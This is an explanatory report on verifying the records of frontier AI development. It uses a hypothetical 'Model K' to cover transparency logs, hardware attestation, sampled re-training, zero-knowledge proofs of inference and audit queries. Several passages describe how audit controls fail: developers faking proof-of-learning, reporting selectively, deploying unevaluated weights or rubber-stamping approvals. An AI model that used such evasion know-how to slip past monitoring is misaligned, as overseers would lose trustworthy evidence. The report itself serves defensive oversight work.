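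Shared witness networks exist but are still small. TrustFabric, the team behind one of them, has placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world. transparency.dev points out that these devices all depend on TrustFabric's reputation, and that the network needs more independent operators. Getting a log witnessed can be simple. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test service that reads public lists of logs every 15 minutes and starts witnessing any new ones, although its operators warn of bugs.

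A public blockchain does a similar job without anyone having to choose witnesses in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a head after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A frontier developer and its regulator can agree on one beforehand, or a law can name one, so ordinary witnesses should usually be enough.

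### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates provide the best evidence of how such logs perform over many years. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from many organisations, called certificate authorities, and a mistake by any one of them can affect any site. In 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack led to the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs.

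A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the certificate. The website sends the certificate and timestamps to visitors' browsers. Since February 2025, Firefox on desktop computers has refused connections if the certificate lacks, in essence, two such timestamps, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that the feature has since reached Android. Website owners can also search the logs for certificates they never requested.

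The system exposed a failure in September 2025. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a widely used service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had made them for internal testing and had entered the wrong addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's did.

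An intact log can still go unread, even by a company with the tools and a strong reason to read it. The certificates were in public logs, but more than 18 months passed between the first one and the public report that exposed them. Cloudflare's own log monitoring service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The company also received too many alerts to review by hand, so it had not switched them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two direct reports before a message on a public mailing list got their attention.

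Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that connect to a service like 1.1.1.1 don't, so they would still have accepted these certificates if Fina had left them out of the logs. Certificate Transparency therefore needs both software that rejects unlogged certificates and independent people who monitor the logs. The logs need supervision too. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes automated checks of whether each log is available, includes the certificates its operator promised to include and remains consistent. Chrome's security engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

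A frontier developer's audit trail would meet these conditions less easily. A website owner can recognise a certificate it never requested, but few people outside the developer could tell that E5 was wrong, and most of them would not be allowed to read it. There is also no equivalent of the browser, though a cloud provider or large customer could play a similar role by refusing to run Model K without proof that the log contained an approval for checkpoint B. Certificate Transparency is strong evidence that Merkle-tree logs work on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that private logs would expose misconduct.

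Public logs also close. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would stop adding to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down three months later. Closing a log does little harm when certificates expire quickly, as Fina's did after a year. But an investigator might need Model K's records a decade after its release, so someone would have to preserve the records and heads when a log closed.

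### SCITT

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) extends the idea from certificates to signed statements about any product. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, such as a test report or a release approval, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets any other rules it has adopted, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, so a reader can check it later without contacting the service.

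For Model K, the evaluator could register E4 with a service that the developer doesn't run. The evaluator would then have its own proof of registration, and the developer could not quietly remove the record. If the test results were too sensitive to share, the evaluator could submit only a hash of them. The service must also record its admission rules in the log, so an auditor could check which rules applied when the service accepted E4.

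Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering a statement with SCITT doesn't make it true, that issuers can choose which statements to register, and that the log may list statements in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them. They advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This would serve the same purpose as browser enforcement, but only if readers followed the advice.

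The architecture is now a Proposed Standard, the first level on the IETF's standards track, which gives it far more standing than an individual draft like Sharif's. The supporting documents are less advanced. As of late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the specification for communicating with a service was in final editing, and that the IETF's steering group would consider one receipt format on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents, many about AI agents. One covers releasing model weights, and another covers registering evaluation criteria before a test begins. The working group has not adopted these individual proposals, so a developer could adopt the general architecture today but would have to choose its own format for AI lifecycle records.

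### Stolen keys and new keys

All of these methods depend on secret keys, which people can steal. Suppose a thief copies the evaluator's key on 1 June 2026, and the evaluator discovers the theft and withdraws the key on 15 June. The thief could have written a new version of E4, dated it 9 March and given it a valid signature. Readers with only the signature could not tell which version was real. An outside timestamp from March would identify the original, because the thief could not obtain one for the forgery.

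Records signed with the evaluator's key between 1 June and 15 June remain doubtful, even with a timestamp, because either the evaluator or the thief could have signed them. The evaluator may also not know when the theft happened. If it could have been as early as February, the real E4 is in doubt too. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a similar limit for their recorder, which can protect records made before an attacker takes over the machine but can't guarantee that later records are true. Publishing heads more often shortens the unprotected period. At one event per second, publishing after every 100 events leaves at most about 100 seconds of records unprotected.

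A thief who steals the log's own key instead can sign false heads, but honest witnesses will refuse to countersign any that conflict with what they have already seen. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a transparency service can then return its log to a point before the theft, create a new key and issue new receipts. Issuers would have to register again any statements registered after that point. Witnesses would reject the shortened log as inconsistent, so the service would have to explain the break publicly and probably start a new log.

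Replacing keys on a schedule, called key rotation, limits the damage from a stolen key. Birkholz and colleagues require regular rotation and tell issuers and services to avoid using one key for several purposes. The developer should record each new public key in the log, signed with the old key, so that readers can follow the change. It must also keep the old public keys. An auditor who examines E4 in 2030 will need the key that the evaluator used in March 2026, the dates when it was valid, and the timestamp showing that the signature existed while the key was valid. Software that only checks whether the key is still valid would wrongly reject E4.

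Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2001 Adams and colleagues used MD5 and SHA-1 to illustrate the length of a hash, and researchers have since found collisions in both. A developer that must keep records for decades should therefore rehash the original files with a newer function and get new timestamps while the old function is still secure.

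## How can a record be tied to the computation it describes?

Signatures and tamper-evident logs can't show that a record was true when someone wrote it. Model K's developer could have trained checkpoint A on a different dataset from the one in E1. The developer's server could also have passed the evaluator's questions to a safer model while reporting checkpoint A's hash. In either case, every signature and log head would still be valid.

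Auditors could get better evidence in four ways. An independent platform could run the job and write the record itself, or a chip could sign a statement about the software it was running. An auditor could also repeat part of the work, or ask the developer for a mathematical proof that the computation took place. All four apply only to computations the developer declares, and none shows whether a test that was run as described measures the right thing.

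### A platform that runs the job

The prototype in *AIBoMGen* takes record-keeping away from the developer. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings through a restricted interface, and the platform does the rest:

1. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, a machine that runs the training inside an isolated software container.
2. The worker downloads the inputs, trains the model, and notes the settings and software environment.
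3. It computes hashes of the inputs and of the outputs, which include the trained model, its scores and the training logs.
4. It writes these hashes into a link file and signs it.
5. It creates and signs a bill of materials, then uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

The link file lists the inputs and outputs of a step, following in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps in a software supply chain. The bill of materials lists the model's components in a standard machine-readable format and refers to the link file. An auditor can check both signatures with the platform's public key and compare the files with the listed hashes. On such a platform, the worker that trained checkpoint A would itself have hashed the dataset in E1, so the developer couldn't substitute another one.

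The auditor has to trust the platform's operator, code and signing key. The prototype signs every job with one key, which is as risky as a single company key. *AIBoMGen* recommends keeping the key in secure hardware and suggests that a production version could give each organisation its own key. An attacker who broke out of the container might also falsify a record. The platform doesn't evaluate the data, so it would accurately record training on a deliberately poisoned dataset.

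The platform's operator is also supposed to be a neutral third party, because if Model K's developer ran it, the developer would again be vouching for its own work. *AIBoMGen* suggests a cloud service backed by a government consumer protection agency. A commercial cloud provider that already rents chips to the developer could also run the platform, but it would have an incentive to please a large customer.

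In tests on a machine with a consumer graphics card, writing the record added about 0.4 seconds to each job, which was 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of one lasting almost four minutes. The added time hardly changed as training got longer, because hashing time depends on the size of the files. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about 17 minutes, which is short compared with months of training.

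The fixed workflows are a bigger obstacle than the cost, because frontier engineers change their training code constantly. The platform covers training but not deployment, and it can't yet automatically link a model's record to that of the model it came from, which E6 would need. The paper presents the platform as a reference design, not a production-ready service.

### Hardware attestation

A chip can take over part of the platform operator's role. Hardware attestation is a statement signed by a chip about which software it is running. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, trusted code hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a value called the measurement:

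m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ H(program))

The measurement works like a hash chain. Later programs can add to it but can't remove anything, so changing a program changes the measurement. Many server chips can also run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside.

An auditor would check an attestation as follows:

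1. Send the chip a new random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old statement.
2. Receive a signed statement containing the random number, the measurement and a hash of the program's output.
3. Check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and check that the manufacturer has not withdrawn it.
4. Build the program from source code that the auditor has reviewed, calculate the measurement it should produce, and compare the two.

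Without the last step, the auditor would know only that a genuine chip had run some program.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this method to safety evaluations, where the developer may want to keep the weights secret and the evaluator may want to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. For Model K, the two would first agree on a test program. The developer would load the encrypted checkpoint A into the TEE, and the evaluator would load the 200 biological weapons tasks. The program would hash the weights, run the tasks, and include the hash and the score in the signed statement. E4 would then no longer depend on the developer's word that checkpoint A produced the answers.

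The result would still apply only to checkpoint A. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking that the code and weights in the TEE are the same during evaluation as during training or deployment. If Model K's deployment tool had to supply an attestation too, the auditor wouldn't have to trust the developer about the hash in E7 either.

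The auditor now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. The manufacturer may have made a design mistake or lost control of its keys. *AIBoMGen* also notes past side-channel flaws in SGX and TDX, two Intel designs for TEEs. A side channel is an unintended clue, such as how long an operation takes, that lets an attacker work out protected data.

Physical attacks are a particular worry in an audit because the audited company may own the machines and have years of access to them. If it extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign statements about software that never ran. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A private company is a weaker opponent than a state, and cameras or surprise inspections at the data centre would make tampering harder.

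Running a finished model, known as inference, takes only slightly longer in a chip's protected mode. Zhu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, in 2024 and found that typical language-model queries ran less than 10% slower in this mode. The chips are already on sale, so an auditor and a developer could begin with single evaluations.

Training is harder to cover. *AIBoMGen* describes several prototypes, including Atlas and AICert. Atlas uses TDX and records training and inference steps in a transparency log. AICert ties training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting weights, but it supports only fine-tuning inside one predefined container. For a frontier training run, the developer would need to attest thousands of chips working together and protect the data passing between them. There is no known public example of this.

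### Re-running samples of training

An auditor can repeat parts of the training to check the record without relying on a special chip. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the data, settings and random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) for each interval. It commits to all of these in a log head. The auditor then chooses some intervals at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The developer has to commit before the auditor chooses, because a developer that already knew the choices could record only those intervals honestly.

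Suppose a fraction f of the intervals is false and the auditor checks k of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest interval, so the probability of finding at least one false interval is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the intervals in a training run have false records, an auditor who repeats 60 intervals chosen at random has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. Sixty checks are enough however long the run is. If Model K's training took 100 days and the developer divided it into 10,000 intervals, each would last about 14 minutes. The auditor could repeat 60 of them in about 14 hours on the same number of machines, using 0.6% of the original computation.

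Sampling is much less likely to catch smaller deceptions. If 1% of the intervals are false, 60 checks will find one only 45% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 checks to reach 95%. If only one interval in 10,000 is false, 60 checks will miss it 99.4% of the time. Sampling could therefore expose a developer that had misreported a large part of a run, but it would probably miss a short period of training on forbidden data, even though that might be enough to give a model a dangerous skill.

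The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false interval it checks. If it recognises only half of them, 60 checks at f = 5% detect at least one false interval 78% of the time instead of 95%. Research on this method has mostly been about whether an attacker can make false intervals look real.

Jia and colleagues introduced the method as proof-of-learning in 2021 to let a model's owner show that it had done the work of training. They argued that faking the evidence would take at least as much work as training honestly. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues found a way to fake it with less work, by altering the training data slightly so that each step led close to a checkpoint the attacker had already chosen. Fang and colleagues showed in 2023 that verifiers could block many of the known attacks by changing their settings, but then devised attacks that took less work and succeeded across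 different settings. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how training works.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a related method, proof-of-training-data, to verify which data a developer used to train a model. The developer commits to its random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to choose a convenient order for the data. The auditor also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples that the developer says came just before it, because models temporarily overfit to recent data. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but someone may design an attack that evades them.

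Even an honest re-run of training rarely produces identical weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Chips of different types may add numbers in different orders, and the differences can grow over many training steps. Auditors therefore have to accept any result within a certain distance of the saved checkpoint, which gives attackers some room to cheat.

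In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training runs exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip by training at higher precision, rounding the intermediate results and recording the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's largest models.

Checking inference is easier. *TOPLOC* describes compact fingerprints of the values inside a model as it runs, designed to stay similar when the chip or the order of additions changes. In its experiments, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. DiFR, a similar method listed by the research training programme MATS, needs only two tokens of output to detect almost perfectly that a provider has compressed a model's numbers to 4 bits. Either method could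 help an auditor who can run the model confirm that checkpoint A produced the answers in E4, but neither would verify the training in E2.

Storing the checkpoints needed to re-run training could be very expensive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 20 petabytes. The developer would also have to save the training algorithm's other working values, or the auditor couldn't resume from a checkpoint accurately.

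The auditor also needs somewhere to run the checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but call this "a tall order" between rival states. A domestic auditor could use the developer's machines under supervision, but would then need a way to check that they were reporting results accurately. There is no known public example of an outside auditor re-running part of a frontier training run.

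### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation on secret numbers gave a certain result without revealing the numbers. In the most useful systems, checking the proof also takes far less work than the computation. A simple test for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, shows how this is possible. Suppose a developer says that A multiplied by B gives C:

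```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The auditor picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 2. Multiplying B by these numbers gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, as it should if C is the product of A and B. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last step would have given 63 and 145. The usual method of multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes 3 million. A wrong answer can occasionally pass, so the auditor repeats the test or picks the random numbers from a very large range.

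This test reveals the matrices, so it isn't zero-knowledge. In a full system, the developer uses hashes to commit to the hidden numbers and then answers random tests about them. A hash function can choose the tests, so the developer can't pick easy ones and the auditor can check the proof later without interacting with the developer.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the provider to one exact set of weights. After the model answers a request, the provider creates a proof that those weights produced the answer. The user checks the proof using the commitment, the input and the answer, without seeing the weights.

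The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, which reduces the work of proving. The cost figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| Measure | Result |
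|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Creating the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

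*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its batch speed. Proving every answer would still be impractical for a provider, because each proof takes at least 70 times the chip time of the answer itself. An auditor could keep the extra computation low by asking for proofs of a small random sample.

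Accounts differ on how much of an answer one proof covers. Pogorelec describes one proof for a request of 1,024 tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) describes each proof as verifying a single token calculated from a context of 1,024 tokens. If Radar Digital is right, a 500-token answer would need 500 proofs totaling about 9.4 gigabytes, and proving even one evaluation would take a lot of computing resources.

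FlashProve is also limited in what it can prove. Its context can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many safety tests, especially those in which a model reasons at length or uses tools. It covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, while chat services usually add some randomness. It also proves results only for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic. If Model K's developer served an ordinary floating-point version, the proof would apply to a closely related model rather than the deployed one.

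Auditors would have to trust the software that checks the proofs, but not the developer, a platform or a chip. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and used Lean to write a slow reference checker. A faster checker, meant for everyday use, agreed with it on every test proof. But as Pogorelec notes, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

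Model K's developer could adopt FlashProve and put a commitment to checkpoint A in E3 and one to checkpoint B in E6. An auditor could then ask for proofs about the answers in E4 and those the public received after E7. Someone, perhaps an auditor working in a clean room, would first have to confirm that each commitment came from the same weights as the hash in the record. FlashProve remains a research prototype, and Radar Digital reports no announced commercial deployment.

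According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company called Attestable announced its own system for the same problem in August 2026. The system has a limit of 16,000 tokens and also uses integer arithmetic. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

### Proving training instead of inference

FlashProve can't show how the developer made the weights. Training is much harder to prove than inference because the developer has to show that it calculated every adjustment to the weights correctly, over a very long series of steps that each depend on the last. Even if FlashProve's ratio of 72 carried over to training, proving a complete frontier run would take 72 times as much computing as the run itself.

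Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proved training for an image model with 10 million parameters. Proving took about 15 minutes per training step of 16 images. The final proof was 1.63 MB and took about 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps. Checking was practical, but proving was far too slow for a frontier model, which may have tens of thousands of times as many parameters. The FlashProve results show that proving time can fall quickly, though so far only for inference.

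### A forecast from 2024 and the position now

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of research and development. They thought minimal versions of evaluation inside TEEs would probably be available soon, and *Attestable Audits* followed in 2025. They were more doubtful about partial re-running because it needs a trusted data centre, and that problem remains. They also estimated that researchers could design and test one kind of secure processor for monitoring AI chips in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

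That forecast concerned agreements between states that might spend heavily on cheating. A national regulator faces an easier problem, since it can send inspectors into a data centre and punish a company that lies to them. Attested evaluation looks like the most practical place for frontier developers to start, because the hardware exists and a test takes far less computing than training. The table compares the methods as of December 2026.

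| Method | What it can show | What the auditor must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that runs the job | These inputs and settings produced this model | The platform's operator, code and key | About 0.4 seconds per small job | Working prototype for small models and fixed workflows |
| Hardware attestation | This program ran on a genuine chip | The manufacturer, the chip's physical security and the reviewed code | Less than 10% for typical inference | Chips on sale; prototypes for evaluations; no known use across a frontier training run |
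| Re-running samples | The sampled intervals match the saved checkpoints | The random selection, the comparison method and the machines used | 0.6% of training for 60 of 10,000 intervals, plus storage | Research on small models; known attacks on early versions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Committed weights produced this answer | The mathematics and the checking software | About 72 to 94 times normal chip time | Prototype for a 400-billion-parameter model with short contexts |
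| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A committed training process produced these weights | The mathematics and the checking software | About 15 minutes per step for 10 million parameters in 2024 | Research on small models |

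## Which audit questions could the records answer?

If Model K's eight records are intact and accurate, an auditor could use them to verify a stated fact, such as whether checkpoint A solved 38 of the 200 biological weapons tasks. The auditor could also check conformity with a rule, such as a requirement that a risk officer approve every checkpoint before release, but would need the text of the rule and a decision about how it applies. To evaluate a risk, such as whether Model K could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor would also have to know whether the 200 tasks resemble the real work and whether a more skilled user could get better answers from the model.

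### Are the deployed weights the evaluated weights?

The auditor starts with the model the public is using and works backwards. If the records are in a database table, with the weights hash in its own column, a query in SQL, the usual database language, could look like this:

```
SELECT d.id AS deployment, d.weights AS deployed_weights,
       e.id AS evaluation, a.id AS approval
FROM records d
LEFT JOIN records e
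  ON  e.event_type = 'Evaluation'
  AND e.weights = d.weights AND e.time < d.time
LEFT JOIN records a
  ON  a.event_type = 'Approval'
  AND a.weights = d.weights AND a.time < d.time
WHERE d.event_type = 'DeploymentCompleted'
  AND d.model = 'Model K';
```

For each deployment, the database looks for an earlier evaluation and an earlier approval with the same weights hash. It returns one row:

| Deployment | Deployed weights | Evaluation | Approval |
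|---|---|---|---|
| K-E7 | f35a… | None | None |

LEFT JOIN keeps a deployment in the results even when it has no matching record. An ordinary join would drop E7 and return an empty table, which an auditor could mistake for a sign that there were no problems.

The auditor then lists the records around E7 to see which weights the evaluator and the risk officer did cover.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Event | Weights |
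|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | 9 March | Evaluation | 7c1e… (checkpoint A) |
| E5 | 12 March | Approval | 7c1e… (checkpoint A) |
| E6 | 24 March | Checkpoint saved | f35a… (checkpoint B), parent 7c1e… |
| E7 | 2 April | Deployment completed | f35a… (checkpoint B) |

The finding could read:

> The developer deployed checkpoint B to the public chat service on 2 April 2026. The audit trail contains no evaluation or approval of checkpoint B. The evaluation in E4 and the approval in E5 apply only to checkpoint A, which the developer used to make checkpoint B.

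The finding leaves open whether someone tested B without logging it, so the auditor has to ask the staff:

- Did the evaluators test B, or begin to, and where are the results?
- Did the risk officer know about the further fine-tuning, or believe that E5 covered later versions?
- What was the fine-tuning for, and who asked for it?
- Who told the deployment tool to release B, given that only the tool signed E7?

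Ojewale and colleagues accept that a trail can't replace these conversations. In their bank chatbot example, investigators no longer have to reconstruct versions and approvals from memory, but they still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. A trail also shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. Staff opened the incident in E8 after B went live, which is a reason to examine the fine-tuning but doesn't prove that it caused the incident.

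A mismatch can have a harmless cause. Developers often compress a model before serving it, by storing each weight with fewer digits, and this changes the hash. If B had been a compressed copy of A, the query would have returned the same row. A record of the compression step, with both hashes, would explain the difference. The auditor should still ask whether anyone tested the compressed version, since compression can change a model's behaviour.

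A match would also leave questions open. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the evaluated model is deployed with different instructions, filters or tools from those tested, and "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere. The query above searches only for records labelled Model K, so it would miss a copy that engineers were using internally under another name.

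### Five more questions

| Question | Records needed | Model K's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluation come before the approval? | E4, E5 and the record that set the score limit | Yes, by almost three days |
| Did the developer report every logged evaluation run, or only the favourable ones? | All evaluation records for checkpoint A, and the published results | The trail has one run, E4, to compare with the published results |
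| Did a restricted dataset enter training? | E1, E2, E3, E6 and the list of restricted datasets | Unknown for the data added in E6 |
| Who waived a control, and had the waiver expired? | Waivers, the company's rules and deployment records | The trail has no waivers |
| Which configuration was live when the incident began? | E7, later configuration changes, E8 and request logs | The one in E7, unless someone changed it without a record |

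Model K passes the timing check, because E5 contains a hash of the evaluation report. But the risk officer may never have opened the report. The auditor should also look for an earlier record of the company's 60-task limit. If the limit first appears in E5, the officer might have chosen it after seeing the score of 38.

A developer can report selectively by testing a model repeatedly and publishing only the best run. If a model's answers vary so much that it exceeds the limit on half of its runs, it has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. To detect selective reporting, the auditor lists every evaluation record with checkpoint A's hash and compares the list with the published results. Staff may have a good reason for leaving out a run, such as a server crash, but they would have to give it.

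An auditor can check whether the published results include every logged run, but there may be other runs that were never logged. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, training tools log an evaluation when it finishes, so someone who expected a bad score could stop the test early and leave no record. If the tools also logged the start of each run, the auditor could look for runs that started but have no results. This wouldn't reveal tests run on a copy of the model outside the logging system.

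To check for restricted data, the auditor traces checkpoint B back through its parents. E6 leads to checkpoint A and to the new fine-tuning data. Checkpoint A leads through E3 and E2 to the dataset in E1. The developer registered that dataset with its sources and licences, but nobody registered the fine-tuning data, so the trail contains only its hash. The missing registration is a second finding, and the auditor can't clear Model K until someone explains where the data came from.

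Even with every dataset registered, comparing hashes would find only exact copies, not a restricted file that someone had edited or merged into a larger one. The auditor would need hashes of individual documents, or access to the data to search for near-copies. Restricted material can also enter the training data indirectly, if the developer trains on answers from another model that learned from that material. A match isn't always a violation, because the developer may have approved and recorded an exception for that source.

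An auditor checking a waiver has to compare its expiry date with the whole time the checkpoint was in service, because a query that checks only the deployment date can miss a violation. Suppose the product director had signed a waiver on 30 March that allowed checkpoint B to run without an evaluation until 6 April. The record would show who waived the control, and the deployment on 2 April would fall within the permitted period. But if B were still in service on 21 April and nobody had evaluated it, the developer would have been breaking its own rule for 15 days.

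The waiver also doesn't establish that the director had the authority to sign it. To check that, the auditor needs a separate record of who may waive which controls. The auditor should also count renewals, since a waiver renewed every week is effectively permanent. A deadline such as "a reasonable period of time", which Anthropic used for delayed alignment audits, gives the auditor no date to check.

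The question about configuration depends on when the incident began, and E8 records only when staff noticed it. Suppose the first harmful answer in the request logs is dated 18 April, an engineer loosened a filter on 19 April, and staff noticed the incident on 21 April. A search for the last configuration change before E8 would find the looser filter, but the first harmful answer came from the configuration in E7. If the developer releases changes in stages, two users may have different configurations at the same moment, so the auditor needs to know which one the affected user had. Even then, the records identify only the configuration on record. To confirm that the servers were running it, the auditor would need something like hardware attestation. Finding the cause of the incident would require experiments, such as sending the same request under the old and new settings.

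### Rules that software checks continuously

An outside auditor might ask these questions once or twice a year, but a compliance officer can have software check some of them whenever a new record arrives. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding "profiles" to their common record format, each with the extra fields and rules that a sector or type of use requires, so a bank and a hospital could use the same format with different rules. One example is a high-risk profile that requires an approval "in scope" before any completed deployment. Another requires checks at set intervals for drift, meaning gradual changes in how the system behaves.

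A frontier developer could write the deployment rule like this:

```
WHEN    a DeploymentStarted record d arrives
ALLOW   the deployment only if an Approval a exists with
          a.weights       = d.weights
          a.configuration = d.configuration
          a.deployment    = d.deployment
          a.signer        on the list of release officers
          a.time          < d.time
          a.expiry        > d.time, if a has an expiry date
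ELSE    block it, log the attempt, alert the compliance officer
```

This rule differs from Ojewale and colleagues' example in two ways. First, it is checked when a deployment starts, so the tool can block it. A rule tied to the record of a completed deployment can only raise an alarm, because the model is already live. Second, the rule defines scope by the weights hash. If scope were defined by the model's name, E5 would satisfy the rule for checkpoint B, since both checkpoints are called Model K.

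The rule needs an exception for emergencies, such as replacing a faulty model at night, or engineers will probably find an unofficial way round it. A waiver that has a named owner and expires after a day or two would leave a record for the compliance officer to review in the morning.

Staff could satisfy the rule without anyone reviewing the model. The risk officer could sign an approval of checkpoint B at 14:58, giving the reason as "routine update", and the tool would deploy the checkpoint at 15:00. The officer could also give the signing key to a script that approves every request automatically. Or an engineer could call the release a "preview" and log it under an event type that the rule doesn't cover.

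The compliance officer could respond by requiring each approval to cite an evaluation of the same weights. But a hurried evaluator could run five easy tasks and log them as an evaluation. Each extra condition makes empty compliance more work and leaves more evidence of it, but doesn't make anyone think harder about the decision. An auditor could look for patterns such as an officer approving every request within two minutes, then ask that officer to explain a few randomly chosen decisions. This kind of questioning has had little attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) surveys existing proposals for AI audits and finds that none would examine what the people involved understand.

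Automatic rules are best suited to things that change often. According to Gomez and colleagues, audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, partly because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Findings about governance, such as who can override a release decision, last longest. Software could therefore check every new checkpoint and configuration, while people review the approval process every few months.

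### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues indicate how much anyone can rely on an auditor's answers. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company did well.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system remotely, with some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true and its practice matches its documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
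| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company is acting in good faith, since the audit may catch mistakes but miss fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of oversight with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company isn't running a deception elaborate enough to defeat continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
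| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several independent teams, with hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Nobody has used an unknown method of evasion, compromised the hardware supply or found a hidden flaw in the cryptographic tools | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

Signed records could remove some of the assumptions at the two lower levels. An AAL-1 auditor normally has to trust the company that the version it provided for testing is the one it released. With the hashes in E4 and E7, and a log head from outside the company, the auditor could check that the company's records agreed and that nobody had revised them since. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described. If a log head already covers the evaluation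 records, staff can't replace a weak result after learning which evaluations the auditor picked.

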